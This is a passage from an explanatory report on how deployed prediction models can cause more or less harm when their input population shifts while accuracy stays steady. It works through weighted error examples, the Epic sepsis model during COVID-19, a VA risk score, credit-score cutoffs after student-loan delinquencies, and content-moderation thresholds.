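In a similar comparison, Wu and colleagues found that the individual models they tested could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%.

The comparison also casts doubt on the version of Example B in which harm falls. When a miss has a weight of 1, expected harm in the first year is 500 if the hospital operates on nobody and 9,550 if it uses the model. In the second year, the figures are 2,000 and 8,200. A hospital that accepted those weights should not have used the model at that cutoff in either year. At a base rate of 5%, using the model is better than operating on nobody only if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. So if the hospital had a good reason to use the model in the first year, expected harm must rise in this example.

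All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, make the same assumption in their calculations on tuberculosis tests, but acknowledge that it is artificial. Where a disease is more common, patients may also have more severe cases, which can be easier to detect.

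A modest change of this kind can reverse the result. Suppose that in the second year, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 88%. The model then misses 40 patients and selects 960 by mistake. It still makes 1,000 errors, so accuracy stays at 90%, and the number of operations rises further, to 2,920. Harm now falls slightly with weights of 10 and 50, from 12,000 to 11,600, but rises with weights of 10 and 1, from 9,550 to 9,640.

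When the base rate changes, accuracy stays level only in special cases, such as Example B, where sensitivity and specificity are equal. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained models for 30 medical image tasks and tested them on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Accuracy differed from the original test result by as much as 41 percentage points. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* warns that comparing accuracy between samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful. Many hospitals with a rising base rate would therefore see their accuracy rise or fall, but a hospital whose accuracy stays level, as in Example B, should not be reassured by that.

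A growing share of high-stakes decisions is thus a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that harm has increased. In Example A, harm rose sharply as that share grew. In Example B, harm rose or fell depending on the weights and on small changes in sensitivity and specificity. If the hospital has the necessary labels, it can find out whether harm rose or fell by counting its misses and false alarms separately.

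### Who chooses the weights

Example B also applies to loans. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to Marta's bank each year, the share who would default rises from 5% to 20%, and the scorecard correctly classifies 90% of each group before and after the change. Wrong refusals fall from 950 to 800, and bad loans rise from 50 to 200. The bank loses far more on a default than it would have earned on a good loan, so it is worse off by its own measure. Applicants might count a wrong refusal as 10 units of harm and a loan they can't repay as 1, in which case harm by their measure falls from 9,550 to 8,200.

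Both sides have done their arithmetic correctly. The earlier argument that nobody should use a model with those weights doesn't apply to the bank, because the bank runs the scorecard to protect its own money. The applicants' figures are also open to challenge, since a weight of 1 seems low for a default that can ruin someone's credit for years.

Ferrer advises setting costs in consultation with experts in the task. Experts can help work out what an error leads to, but their advice doesn't settle how bad one outcome is compared with another. Flores and colleagues use the example of prostate cancer, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. A surgeon knows better than a patient how often the treatment has this effect, but patients differ in how they would weigh the two outcomes, so any single cost ratio is wrong for some of them.

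Published weights for errors vary a great deal, as do the reasons for them. Wu and colleagues judged severity most carefully. Three physicians rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, considering only medical harm to the patient, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The researchers gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24, which they chose because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the AI systems. That stability is useful in a ranking, but it isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

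Wu and colleagues also use a loose definition of agreement among the physicians. They report that 95.5% of ratings were concordant, but three physicians could score the same action 7, 8 and 9, for mild, moderate and severe harm, and still count as agreeing. Those ratings imply weights of 1, 8 and 24. Most ratings were closer than that, with 84% identical or nearly so.

*HALF* (2025), a method for testing the fairness of language models, uses much flatter weights of 1, 2 and 3 for mild, moderate and severe areas of use. It also allows an area to move to a higher category when the setting changes. Translation, for example, becomes severe when the text is a medical consent form or an asylum application. If people used a general translation tool for more asylum applications, the stakes would rise even if the tool stayed the same.

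In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which tests AI on questions about medical images, a language model drafted the levels of harm and the researchers reviewed them. The people who would suffer from the errors did not set the weights in any of these three cases. This may not matter much for research that compares models. But a hospital or bank has less excuse for leaving those people out when it decides whether its system has become more harmful, since it can ask its own patients or customers.

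Even when everyone agrees on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the right choice can differ from place to place. Bentley and colleagues compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. The first finds 81% of infected people and clears 99% of uninfected people, while the second finds 88% but clears only 86%. In the United States, where about 5% of people were infected, switching to the second test would wrongly flag about 38 people for each extra infection it found. In the Ivory Coast, where about 55% were infected, it would wrongly flag 1.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm in both countries, switching does more harm than good in the United States but is beneficial overall in the Ivory Coast. Bentley and colleagues say the value of the trade-off depends on local priorities and resources.

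No choice of weights can make up for bad labels. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study of a method for making models fairer, notes that whether a shift in errors is harmful depends partly on whether the labels reflect true need. If a hospital records a disease only when a doctor finds it, people who rarely see a doctor will count as healthy even when they are sick. The model can then send them home, and the hospital will record a correct decision and no harm.

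### Testing a conclusion with other weights

The weights are open to dispute, so the clinic in Example A should check whether its conclusion depends on them. The simplest way is to repeat the sum with different weights. The table uses the clinic's weights and the two published sets, both designed for other purposes. The last column shows the results if errors on high-stakes calls fall to 2%.

| Weights | Harm last year | Harm this year | Harm this year with 2% high-stakes errors |
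|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (*HALF*) | 55.5 | 62.5 (+13%) | 58 (+5%) |
| 1, 8, 24 (Wu and colleagues) | 93 | 160 (+72%) | 124 (+33%) |
| 1, 10, 100 (the clinic) | 140 | 365 (+161%) | 215 (+54%) |

Harm rises in every case, but the size of the rise depends heavily on the weights. The clinic can say with some confidence that its callers now face more expected harm, but it should be much more careful about saying that harm has more than doubled.

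*Adapt or Calibrate?* found a similar pattern with real data. The ranking of the methods it tested hardly changed between equal weights, weights of 1, 2 and 4, and weights of 1, 3 and 9. But on one set of medical images, the steepest weights roughly halved the share of the workload that the system could handle while keeping weighted errors at or below 20%. On another set, that share rose slightly. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, by contrast, changing the weights reordered the systems in the middle of the ranking.

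A few sets of weights can't cover every possible objection, but using only the order of the categories sometimes works better. *AI Harmonics* (2025) does this for harms from AI incidents, so changing a severity score from 9 to 10 makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. For the clinic, this means counting the errors at each level or worse. In the main version of Example A, the total is 50 errors in both years, but errors that are intermediate or worse rise from 5 to 10, and high-stakes errors rise from 0.5 to 2.5. None of these counts falls, so harm can't fall under any weights that make a more serious error at least as bad as a less serious one.

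When there are two kinds of error, the clinic or hospital can look for the ratio of their harms at which the conclusion switches between harm rising and harm falling. In Example B that ratio is 1, where a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over a plausible range of ratios instead of picking one. Suppose the hospital's doctors disagree about the exact ratio, but all think a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Harm rises across that whole range, so their disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. If the range included 1, an average could hide that some doctors should conclude harm had fallen, so the hospital should also report the ratio at which the conclusion switches.

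The range also has to include the values that people dispute. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, studied models that flag suspected money laundering in Bitcoin transactions, where the share of illicit transactions fell from 14.3% to 5.3%. They added up misses and false alarms, weighting a miss 10 times and then 25 times as heavily as a false alarm. Cutoffs based on past data led to losses that were on average 51% and 75% larger, respectively, than those from the best cutoffs in hindsight. They chose the two weights as plausible examples, because regulators' real losses from each kind of error are seldom observable. But both weights treat a miss as much worse than a false alarm, which someone with a wrongly frozen account might not accept. The study also doesn't show harm rising at steady accuracy, because the researchers retrained the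 model for each period and it performed much worse on later data.

The version of Example A with fewer high-stakes errors shows what to do when the test based on order fails. Total errors fall from 50 to 48.5 per thousand, but intermediate or worse errors rise from 5 to 8.5, and high-stakes errors double from 0.5 to 1. If all errors are treated as nearly equal, with weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5, harm falls slightly, from about 51.2 to 50.5. To accept those weights, the clinic would have to believe that sending no ambulance for a heart attack is only one and a half times as bad as booking a check-up too late.

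## Hospitals: sepsis alerts when the patients changed

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software to spot the condition. One popular tool is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records software company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, using information such as age, test results and medication. If the score reaches the hospital's cutoff, staff get an alert.

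In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed who was in these hospitals within a few weeks, while the model kept running. This case has real alert counts, but it lacks some of the numbers that were assumed for the invented clinic in the previous section.

### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the model's scores for November 2019 to late April 2020 from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They lined up the scores by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, used a cutoff of 6, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

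| Week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts than three weeks before it. The share of patients with an alert generally rose in the larger hospitals, while the change varied more among the smaller ones.

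Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many relatively healthy people stayed away. At the same time, patients with COVID-19 were arriving. More than a quarter of people hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, according to earlier research that Wong and colleagues cite.

If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the fall in patient numbers alone would have raised the share from about 9% to 14%. The 410 extra alerts added the remaining 6 percentage points or so. If the extra alerts are counted before the fall in patient numbers, they add only about 4 points, because 410 is a smaller share of 10,159 patients than of 6,634. As with Kitagawa's method, the split depends partly on a convention.

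The weekly figures separate the two causes better. In the first week after the first case, alerts fell from 921 to 911 a day, but the share rose because there were 1,237 fewer patients. The number of alerts began to rise only a week later.

Cancelling operations can't add alerts. It leaves the number unchanged if the patients who stayed away would never have triggered one, and lowers it otherwise. The 410 extra alerts must therefore have another cause, and more than 410 may have been new. If the missing patients would have triggered alerts as often as everyone else, about 620 of the original 953 daily alerts would have remained, and about 740 a day would have been new.

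### How well the case fits the definition

The change came from the patients, as the definition requires, and the model was probably the same throughout. Wong and colleagues applied one cutoff to the whole period. They don't discuss model versions, but Epic didn't release the second version until 2022. *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article by Piatek from Michigan's hospital system, reports that some hospitals set their cutoff at 5, so Wong and colleagues' counts may differ from the number of alerts nurses saw.

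It is harder to tell whether high-stakes decisions became more common. A false alert usually takes up staff time and may lead to an unnecessary test or antibiotics, whereas a missing alert for a patient with sepsis can lead to a death. Alert counts leave out missing alerts, just as the count of operations in Example B left out misses. Since the patients were much sicker on average, high-stakes decisions, both to alert and not to alert, probably made up a larger share than before, but the alert counts are only indirect evidence of that.

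The biggest gap is accuracy, which Wong and colleagues did not evaluate. Their study can't show whether the extra alerts were correct.

The alert counts don't show how many of the extra alerts were correct. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. When the model gave an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff had to check eight people to find one case. Suppose 12% of the original 953 daily alerts, or about 114, were correct. Precision would then have fallen to about 8% if all 410 extra alerts were false, or risen to about 38% if they were all correct.

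There is some reason to think accuracy fell. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other problems very sick people have. They compared hospitals rather than time periods, but a hospital that fills with very sick people becomes more like the ones where the model did worse.

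### Switching the alerts off

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could cope with. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's committee on clinical AI, told Piatek that the levels "felt untenable".

Singh helped write two differing accounts of what went wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to a medical journal. They argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. The letter gives no accuracy figures. The 24-hospital study, published four months later, treats worsening performance as only one possibility and adds that even correct alerts can be disruptive when resources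 are short.

The later account is more cautious, and the evidence supports it better. The difference also matters for the definition. If the letter is right, the model performed worse, which is ordinary drift. If the alerts were mostly correct, Michigan was more like the imaginary hospital with a perfect triage model and too few nurses.

Pausing the alerts saved nurses some time during a crisis, but the hospital also lost any correct warnings the model would have given. None of these studies measured how the pause affected patients.

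The loss may have been fairly small. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, note that earlier research on admitted patients found a sensitivity of only 33%. They studied the first version in two Houston emergency departments in 2023, and half of the 2,253 patients who had both sepsis and an alert got the alert only after the sepsis had begun. A correct alert might also have prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection and COVID-19 is viral.

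Still, the model flagged one in three sepsis patients, and the hospital gave up those warnings when its patients were unusually ill. Pausing the alerts was reasonable given what the nurses reported, but it doesn't prove that the alerts were wrong. The hospital later resumed alerts from the first version of the model, before moving to the second in late 2024.

### The second version

The new version is a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to figures from Epic in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

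This validation covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, including Michigan. Its main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Across the four systems, the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

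Precision was still low. At a cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases, it ranged from 13% at Michigan, where about seven in eight flagged patients did not develop sepsis, to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total, but precision remained low.

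Even these figures leave out some of the hardest cases. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The validation took place years after the first COVID-19 wave, so it can't show how well the new version would perform after a similar change. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea because it reports results by age. The study tested the new version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, using the same cutoff of 25 for every patient.

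| | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 68% |
| Precision | 23% | 14% |

Sepsis was ten times as common among the older patients, yet a smaller share of their alerts was correct. In Example B, precision rose with the base rate, but here it fell because specificity was so much lower for the older patients. By these figures, the model correctly classified roughly 99% of the younger group's stays and 68% of the older group's. If a hospital's patients became older, the model would probably send more alerts, a larger share of them false, and its accuracy would fall.

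This makes sepsis models a poor place to look for a shift toward high-stakes decisions while accuracy stays steady. Their accuracy is also hard to measure. It varies with the definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found, and an alert can prompt the antibiotic order that researchers later count as a sign of sepsis.

### Cases where someone tracked both

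Some other medical models performed about as well after their patients changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a model that checks chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group for 14 conditions. Its average AUROC barely changed during the first COVID-19 wave, although a statistical test detected changes in the X-rays. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* studied a tool for managing the use of blood cultures. Over a year from October 2021, the tool's AUROC averaged 0.78, within the range of earlier tests, even though 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and none in the training data did.

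These results show that a model can keep ranking patients well as the population changes. But the AUROC doesn't depend on any cutoff, so a steady value doesn't show how many patients a model flagged or how serious the decisions were. Performance can also decline. In a simulated deployment at seven Toronto hospitals, described in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found that a model for predicting deaths got worse for several groups of patients after one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests.

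The most useful record comes from the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), which scores more than five million people for their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The VA uses the scores to identify the 10% at highest risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to each year's patients from 2016 to 2020 and compared the predictions with what happened.

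| Per 100,000 veterans | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 1,820 | 1,420 |
| False alarms | 8,170 | 8,570 |
| Misses | 1,940 | 1,540 |
| Accuracy | 89.87% | 89.87% |

Accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, but precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The explanation is Example B in reverse. The share of veterans who went to hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so there were 400 fewer misses and 400 more false alarms per 100,000 people.

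Kolla and colleagues describe this as deteriorating performance. By the rule from Example B, however, the errors did less harm in 2020 if a miss is worse than a false alarm. There were fewer misses because fewer veterans went to hospital or died, not because the model had improved. It found about 48% of those veterans in both years. It also correctly flagged 400 fewer people per 100,000, so the VA had fewer chances to help someone who needed it.

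Developers built the model on data from 2016, so its results for that year may look better than they should. Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that quarantine measures may explain some of the fall in hospital stays. If the model flagged a veteran who needed a hospital bed in 2020 but stayed at home and survived, that would count as a false alarm.

The VA, however, flags the top 10% of veterans by risk every year, so the share flagged can't rise, and this case isn't a shift toward high-stakes decisions. The risk level needed to be flagged changes with the population. If an epidemic doubled the number of seriously ill veterans, the VA would still flag 10% and would miss many of the additional patients. With a fixed cutoff score like the one in the 24-hospital study, the same epidemic could produce many more alerts, which nurses would notice much sooner than a rise in missed patients.

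## Lending: more refusals from the same scoring model

A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed credit score is much like the 24 hospitals that used a fixed alert cutoff. If its applicants' credit records get worse, it refuses more of them, even though the model hasn't changed. This very probably happened in the United States in 2025, when missed student-loan payments began to appear on credit reports again after nearly five years.

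### How a fixed score sorts applicants

Marta's bank has its own scorecard, on which a high score means high risk. Many US lenders use scores that other companies calculate from a person's credit report. These usually run from 300 to 850, with the safest borrowers at the top. An invented car lender might apply such a score to Marta's $8,000 loan like this:

| Score | Decision |
|---|---|
| 720 or more | Approve at 7% interest |
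| 660–719 | Approve at 18% interest |
| 620–659 | A loan officer decides |
| Below 620 | Refuse |

Over four years, Marta would pay about $1,200 in interest at the lower rate and $3,300 at the higher one. One new entry on her credit report could move her down several rows.

FICO, whose credit score is widely used in the US, explains in *Are FICO Scores "Artificially Inflated?"* that the score only ranks borrowers, so the rows don't stand for fixed levels of risk. In its illustration, 10 people repay for every one who doesn't at a score of 660, but only three do at 620. Those odds change with unemployment, house prices and lenders' own practices, so FICO advises lenders to check whether their cutoffs still make sense.

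### Student loans return to credit reports

The US government paused payments on federal student loans in 2020. Payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year nobody reported missed payments to the credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit reports. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, looked at borrowers who were up to date in late 2024 but at least 90 days behind in the first quarter of 2025.

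| Score before | Borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620–719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| Above 720 | 0.4 million | −177 |

The New York Fed's researchers measured these falls but did not count refusals. They inferred that many of the 2.4 million people who started above 620 could have got new credit before and would now pay more for it or be turned down.

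A cutoff of 620 is realistic for mortgages. McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, notes that lenders have recently made almost no mortgages to people below that score and few to people below 660. The invented car lender would refuse someone who started at 719 and lost the average 140 points, ending at 579. It would also refuse someone in the top group who lost the average 177 points, unless they started at 797 or higher. On these averages, most of the 2.4 million would fall below the cutoff, while the lender would have refused the other 3.2 million anyway.

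That figure is closer to an upper limit on extra refusals than an estimate of them, because some people lost fewer points than average and many had no plans to borrow. People refused by one lender may also get an expensive loan from another. Those with scores below 620 still owed about 17% of car-loan debt in 2023, according to *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024).

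The result also depends on which credit score is used. The New York Fed used one from the credit bureau Equifax. FICO's spring *Credit Insights* report (2026) counted 7.1 million people with a new student-loan delinquency and found that their FICO scores had fallen by an average of 62 points since January 2025. *The Hidden Costs of Delinquency*, from the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, projected that a typical borrower with a score of 684 would drop to about 519. The average drop measured by the New York Fed would leave that borrower at 544, and FICO's would leave them at 622, where the invented lender would send the application to a loan officer. FICO's average is probably too small for this borrower, because people who start with higher scores tend to lose more points. Still, FICO reports that 90% of top US lenders use its score, so the Equifax figures may exaggerate how many people crossed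 a typical lender's cutoff.

The national average FICO score fell by two points between October 2024 and October 2025, so a lender that watched only the average could easily have missed the change.

A second wave followed when borrowers reached 270 days without paying, which puts a federal student loan into default. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that 3.6 million people defaulted in the six months to March 2026. Their average score had already fallen from 567 in the third quarter of 2024 to 476 by the end of 2025. Many started below 620, so this wave probably caused fewer new refusals than its size suggests.

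The rate at which student loans newly became seriously late has since fallen from 14.26% to 7.72%, though 10.9% of balances were at least 90 days late in the third quarter of 2026, according to *New York Fed* (Farrington, 2026), an article on the bank's latest figures.

### Did accuracy hold in 2025?

Borrowers who were behind or newly in default on student loans made up only about 2% of people with credit records, according to the New York Fed's 2026 post. Suppose they make up 20 of a lender's 1,000 applicants, and their new records move all 20 from approval to refusal. If five of them would have defaulted, the number of correct decisions about this group falls from 15 to five. The lender's overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size, while 15 more people are wrongly refused.

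If 10 of the 20 would have defaulted, accuracy wouldn't change. Even if all 20 would have repaid, it would fall by just two points. Steady accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the lender treated these applicants correctly.

Some evidence suggests that the lower scores were justified. Liberty Street Economics found that among people who defaulted on student loans, 56% of those with a credit card were behind on at least one card by early 2026, and nearly 40% of those with a car loan were behind on it. But these people had missed about nine months of payments, so they are probably in more trouble than the average borrower whose score fell.

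Other evidence points the other way. Among people with both a credit card and a student loan, FICO found that 13.7% had fallen seriously behind on a card and 18.9% on a student loan. FICO suggests that many people had got out of the habit of paying student loans or had never started, and that problems with the companies collecting the payments contributed. Someone who missed a student-loan payment for those reasons might still have repaid a car loan.

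The companies that sell credit scores haven't settled whether those scores still predict as well as they used to. VantageScore's annual assessment (2026), which covers June 2023 to June 2025, reports that its score predicted better than its rivals', but that comparison doesn't show whether its own accuracy fell. A lender that waits two years to label loans as repaid or defaulted won't know how its spring 2025 loans turned out until 2027.

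The student-loan case plausibly meets the four conditions in the definition, but this isn't proven. The scoring formulas could stay the same throughout, but no public figures show how many lenders kept their cutoffs. The fourth condition, that the cause lies in the incoming cases, depends on what counts as a change in a case. Many borrowers were already behind in 2024, and only their records changed in 2025. A scoring model works from the record, so a changed record can reasonably count as a changed case. But some of the extra refusals may have been corrections, since lenders would have approved those borrowers only because they couldn't see the missed payments.

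### Payment relief moved scores the other way

In March 2020, Congress passed a pandemic relief law, the CARES Act, that required lenders to report many loans with paused payments as up to date. Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) shows the effect on people who had been behind on student loans in 2019 but not in default. Their median score rose from 501 to 575 in a year. Driscoll and colleagues report that the share of all borrowers with scores below 620 fell from about 23% to 18% over the pandemic.

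Higher scores should have led to more approvals in 2020 if cutoffs had stayed the same, but banks tightened their standards, so the first condition fails for that year. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared credit inquiries with new accounts among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores. The share of these applicants who got new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low. The same comparison for 2025 would give much better evidence about refusals than the score changes alone.

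Lending picked up later. Credit-card companies opened 58.8% more accounts in 2022 than in 2020, according to TransUnion's *More Consumers Migrating to Higher Credit Scores Since Beginning of Pandemic*, a summary of a study by another credit bureau. Higher scores probably helped, but demand had also recovered and lenders had become more willing to lend, so it's unclear how many additional approvals resulted from the higher scores.

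The evidence on accuracy is better here than for 2025, because lenders made these loans and could see what happened. TransUnion found that people whose scores had recently risen and who took out a personal loan in the third quarter of 2021 fell behind about as often as people with scores 25 points lower had before the pandemic. For car loans the gap was 10 points. If FICO's illustrative odds of repayment shrink by the same proportion with each point from 660 down to 620, a borrower at 660 has about a 9% chance of not repaying, while one 25 points lower, at 635, has about a 17% chance.

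Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores*, found a similar problem with credit cards. People whose scores had risen above 600 during the pandemic later fell behind on payments more often than people who had made the same climb in earlier years.

TransUnion says scores still ranked borrowers very well. VantageScore (2023) measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a score that can't separate defaulters from other borrowers and 100 for a perfect one. It reports about 77 for existing accounts and 70 for new ones between June 2020 and June 2022, but warns that relief programmes make comparisons with other periods difficult.

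Both findings can be true. A score can still rank borrowers roughly correctly while the people just above a cutoff become riskier, much as a sepsis model can keep a steady AUROC while sending far more alerts. A lender with a fixed cutoff would then wrongly approve more borrowers, but its overall accuracy might barely fall because most borrowers' scores hadn't changed much.

Score changes can also distort figures for separate groups of borrowers. In the third quarter of 2023, 15.2% of car-loan debt owed by people with scores below 620 was at least 30 days late. When Driscoll and colleagues grouped borrowers by their 2019 scores instead, the figure was 10.4%. The overall rate was 3.5% either way. Many of the stronger borrowers had moved out of the lowest group, so the late-payment rate was higher among those who remained. A bank that calculated expected harm by score band could wrongly conclude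 that its model had deteriorated for low-scoring borrowers when many of them had changed bands.

### For whom is a decision high-stakes?

As with the weights in Example B, the bank and its applicants can disagree about which decisions are high-stakes. A bank worried about defaults might say the student-loan reports reduced its high-stakes decisions, because it approved fewer risky loans. Applicants worried about wrong refusals would say the reports increased them, because the bank refused more applications.

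If the bank counts serious harm to either itself or the applicant, nearly every car loan decision is high-stakes, so the share of high-stakes decisions hardly changes, as in the surgery example. The bank already tracks its own losses closely, so it would learn more from a separate count of refusals that could seriously hurt applicants.

Identifying high-stakes refusals would require knowing what each loan is for. FICO found that people with both a car loan and a mortgage were slightly less likely to fall seriously behind on the car loan than on the mortgage (2.9% against 3.4%), and suggests that this is partly because cars are so important to daily life. This is a reason to take refused car loans seriously, but it doesn't show which applicants would be hurt most. None of the student-loan research recorded what people wanted to borrow for. The claim that high-stakes refusals became more common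 in 2025 therefore depends on inferring both that refusals rose and that enough of the new ones were serious.

### When ratings fall for everyone at once

An older debate about business loans concerns a model that can reduce lending to almost everybody at once. Banks must fund part of each loan with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Under the international Basel II rules of 2004, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and loans to riskier borrowers required more capital.

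For a standard corporate loan, the Basel formula requires capital worth about 7.4% of the loan if the borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, and 9.2% if the chance is 2%. A bank with $10 million of capital can therefore support about $135 million of such loans in a good year. If a recession doubles every borrower's estimated chance of default, the same capital supports only $109 million. The bank must find more capital or cut lending by about a fifth, and losses on existing loans may also be reducing the $10 million. Banks usually hold more capital than the minimum, which reduces the effect.

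A bank can then refuse a loan to a company whose own rating hasn't changed, because other borrowers' lower ratings have used up the bank's capital. If many banks cut lending at the same time, more companies fail and ratings drop again. Economists call this procyclicality, meaning that a rule amplifies the economy's ups and downs.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of rating. A point-in-time rating estimates the chance of default under current conditions. A through-the-cycle rating averages over good and bad years, so it changes less when a recession starts. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of default in a normal year and 2% in a recession, and one year in four is a recession. Its through-the-cycle estimate would stay at 1.25% in both kinds of year.

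The argument for letting ratings move is that lending is riskier in a recession. A bank that holds too little capital may fail, leaving depositors or taxpayers to pay. Smoothed ratings are also hard to check, because defaults in any single year should differ from the long-run average, so a bank with an overly optimistic model could keep blaming high defaults on a bad year.

The argument for smoothing is that a sensible precaution for one bank can do a lot of damage when every bank takes it. Companies that would have repaid lose their funding and may have to lay people off. A single bank has little reason to account for that damage.

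Both arguments are sound, but banks and regulators don't have to use the same rating for everything. A bank can let its forecasts move with the economy while regulators make the capital requirement less sensitive to them. The later Basel III rules move partly in this direction by letting national authorities require extra capital in a boom and release it in a downturn. This helps only if the authorities are willing to require the extra capital while business is good.

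A point-in-time model can meet the accuracy condition, for example by predicting a default rate of 1% in a normal year and 2% in a recession when the actual rates match. The condition that the model and cutoff stay the same is harder to meet. A bank that runs short of capital may refuse companies it would previously have accepted at the same rating, which amounts to moving the cutoff. Only refusals caused by lower ratings at an unchanged cutoff could fit the definition.

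When many banks tighten together, each refusal may also become more serious, as it did when two lenders in Marta's town closed.

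## Content moderation and general-purpose assistants

A social media platform can impose more kinds of penalty than a lender, which mostly approves, refuses or charges more. Some of the platform's penalties are much harsher than others. If a crisis changes what people post, more posts can qualify for the harsher penalties even though the software hasn't changed.

### From a warning label to a police referral

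A rough ranking of a platform's options depends on how much a mistake would hurt the person who posted:

| Decision | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Warning label | Viewers have to click before they see the post |
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see the post, and its author may not know why |
| Removal | Nobody can see the post |
| Account suspension | The user loses their audience, contacts and perhaps income |
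| Referral to police | An innocent person may face an investigation |

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) classifies warnings and reduced reach as soft moderation, and removals and suspensions as hard moderation. Harsher actions aren't always more harmful. For example, removing the only video of an attack on a hospital may do more harm than suspending an account that posts jokes. Ranking actions by harshness also leaves out the harm to other people when a platform keeps a dangerous post up.

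Suppose a platform uses a classifier to score videos from 0 to 1 for graphic violence. The platform puts a warning label on videos that score at least 0.6 and removes those that reach 0.9. In a quiet month, most of the videos it acts on are film clips and minor accidents that score below 0.9. Then a war starts and people post footage of the dead and wounded. More videos score above 0.9, so removals make up a larger share of the platform's decisions. Similarly, a classifier for threats could send more posts to the police during a riot, and one for fake accounts could suspend more users before an election.

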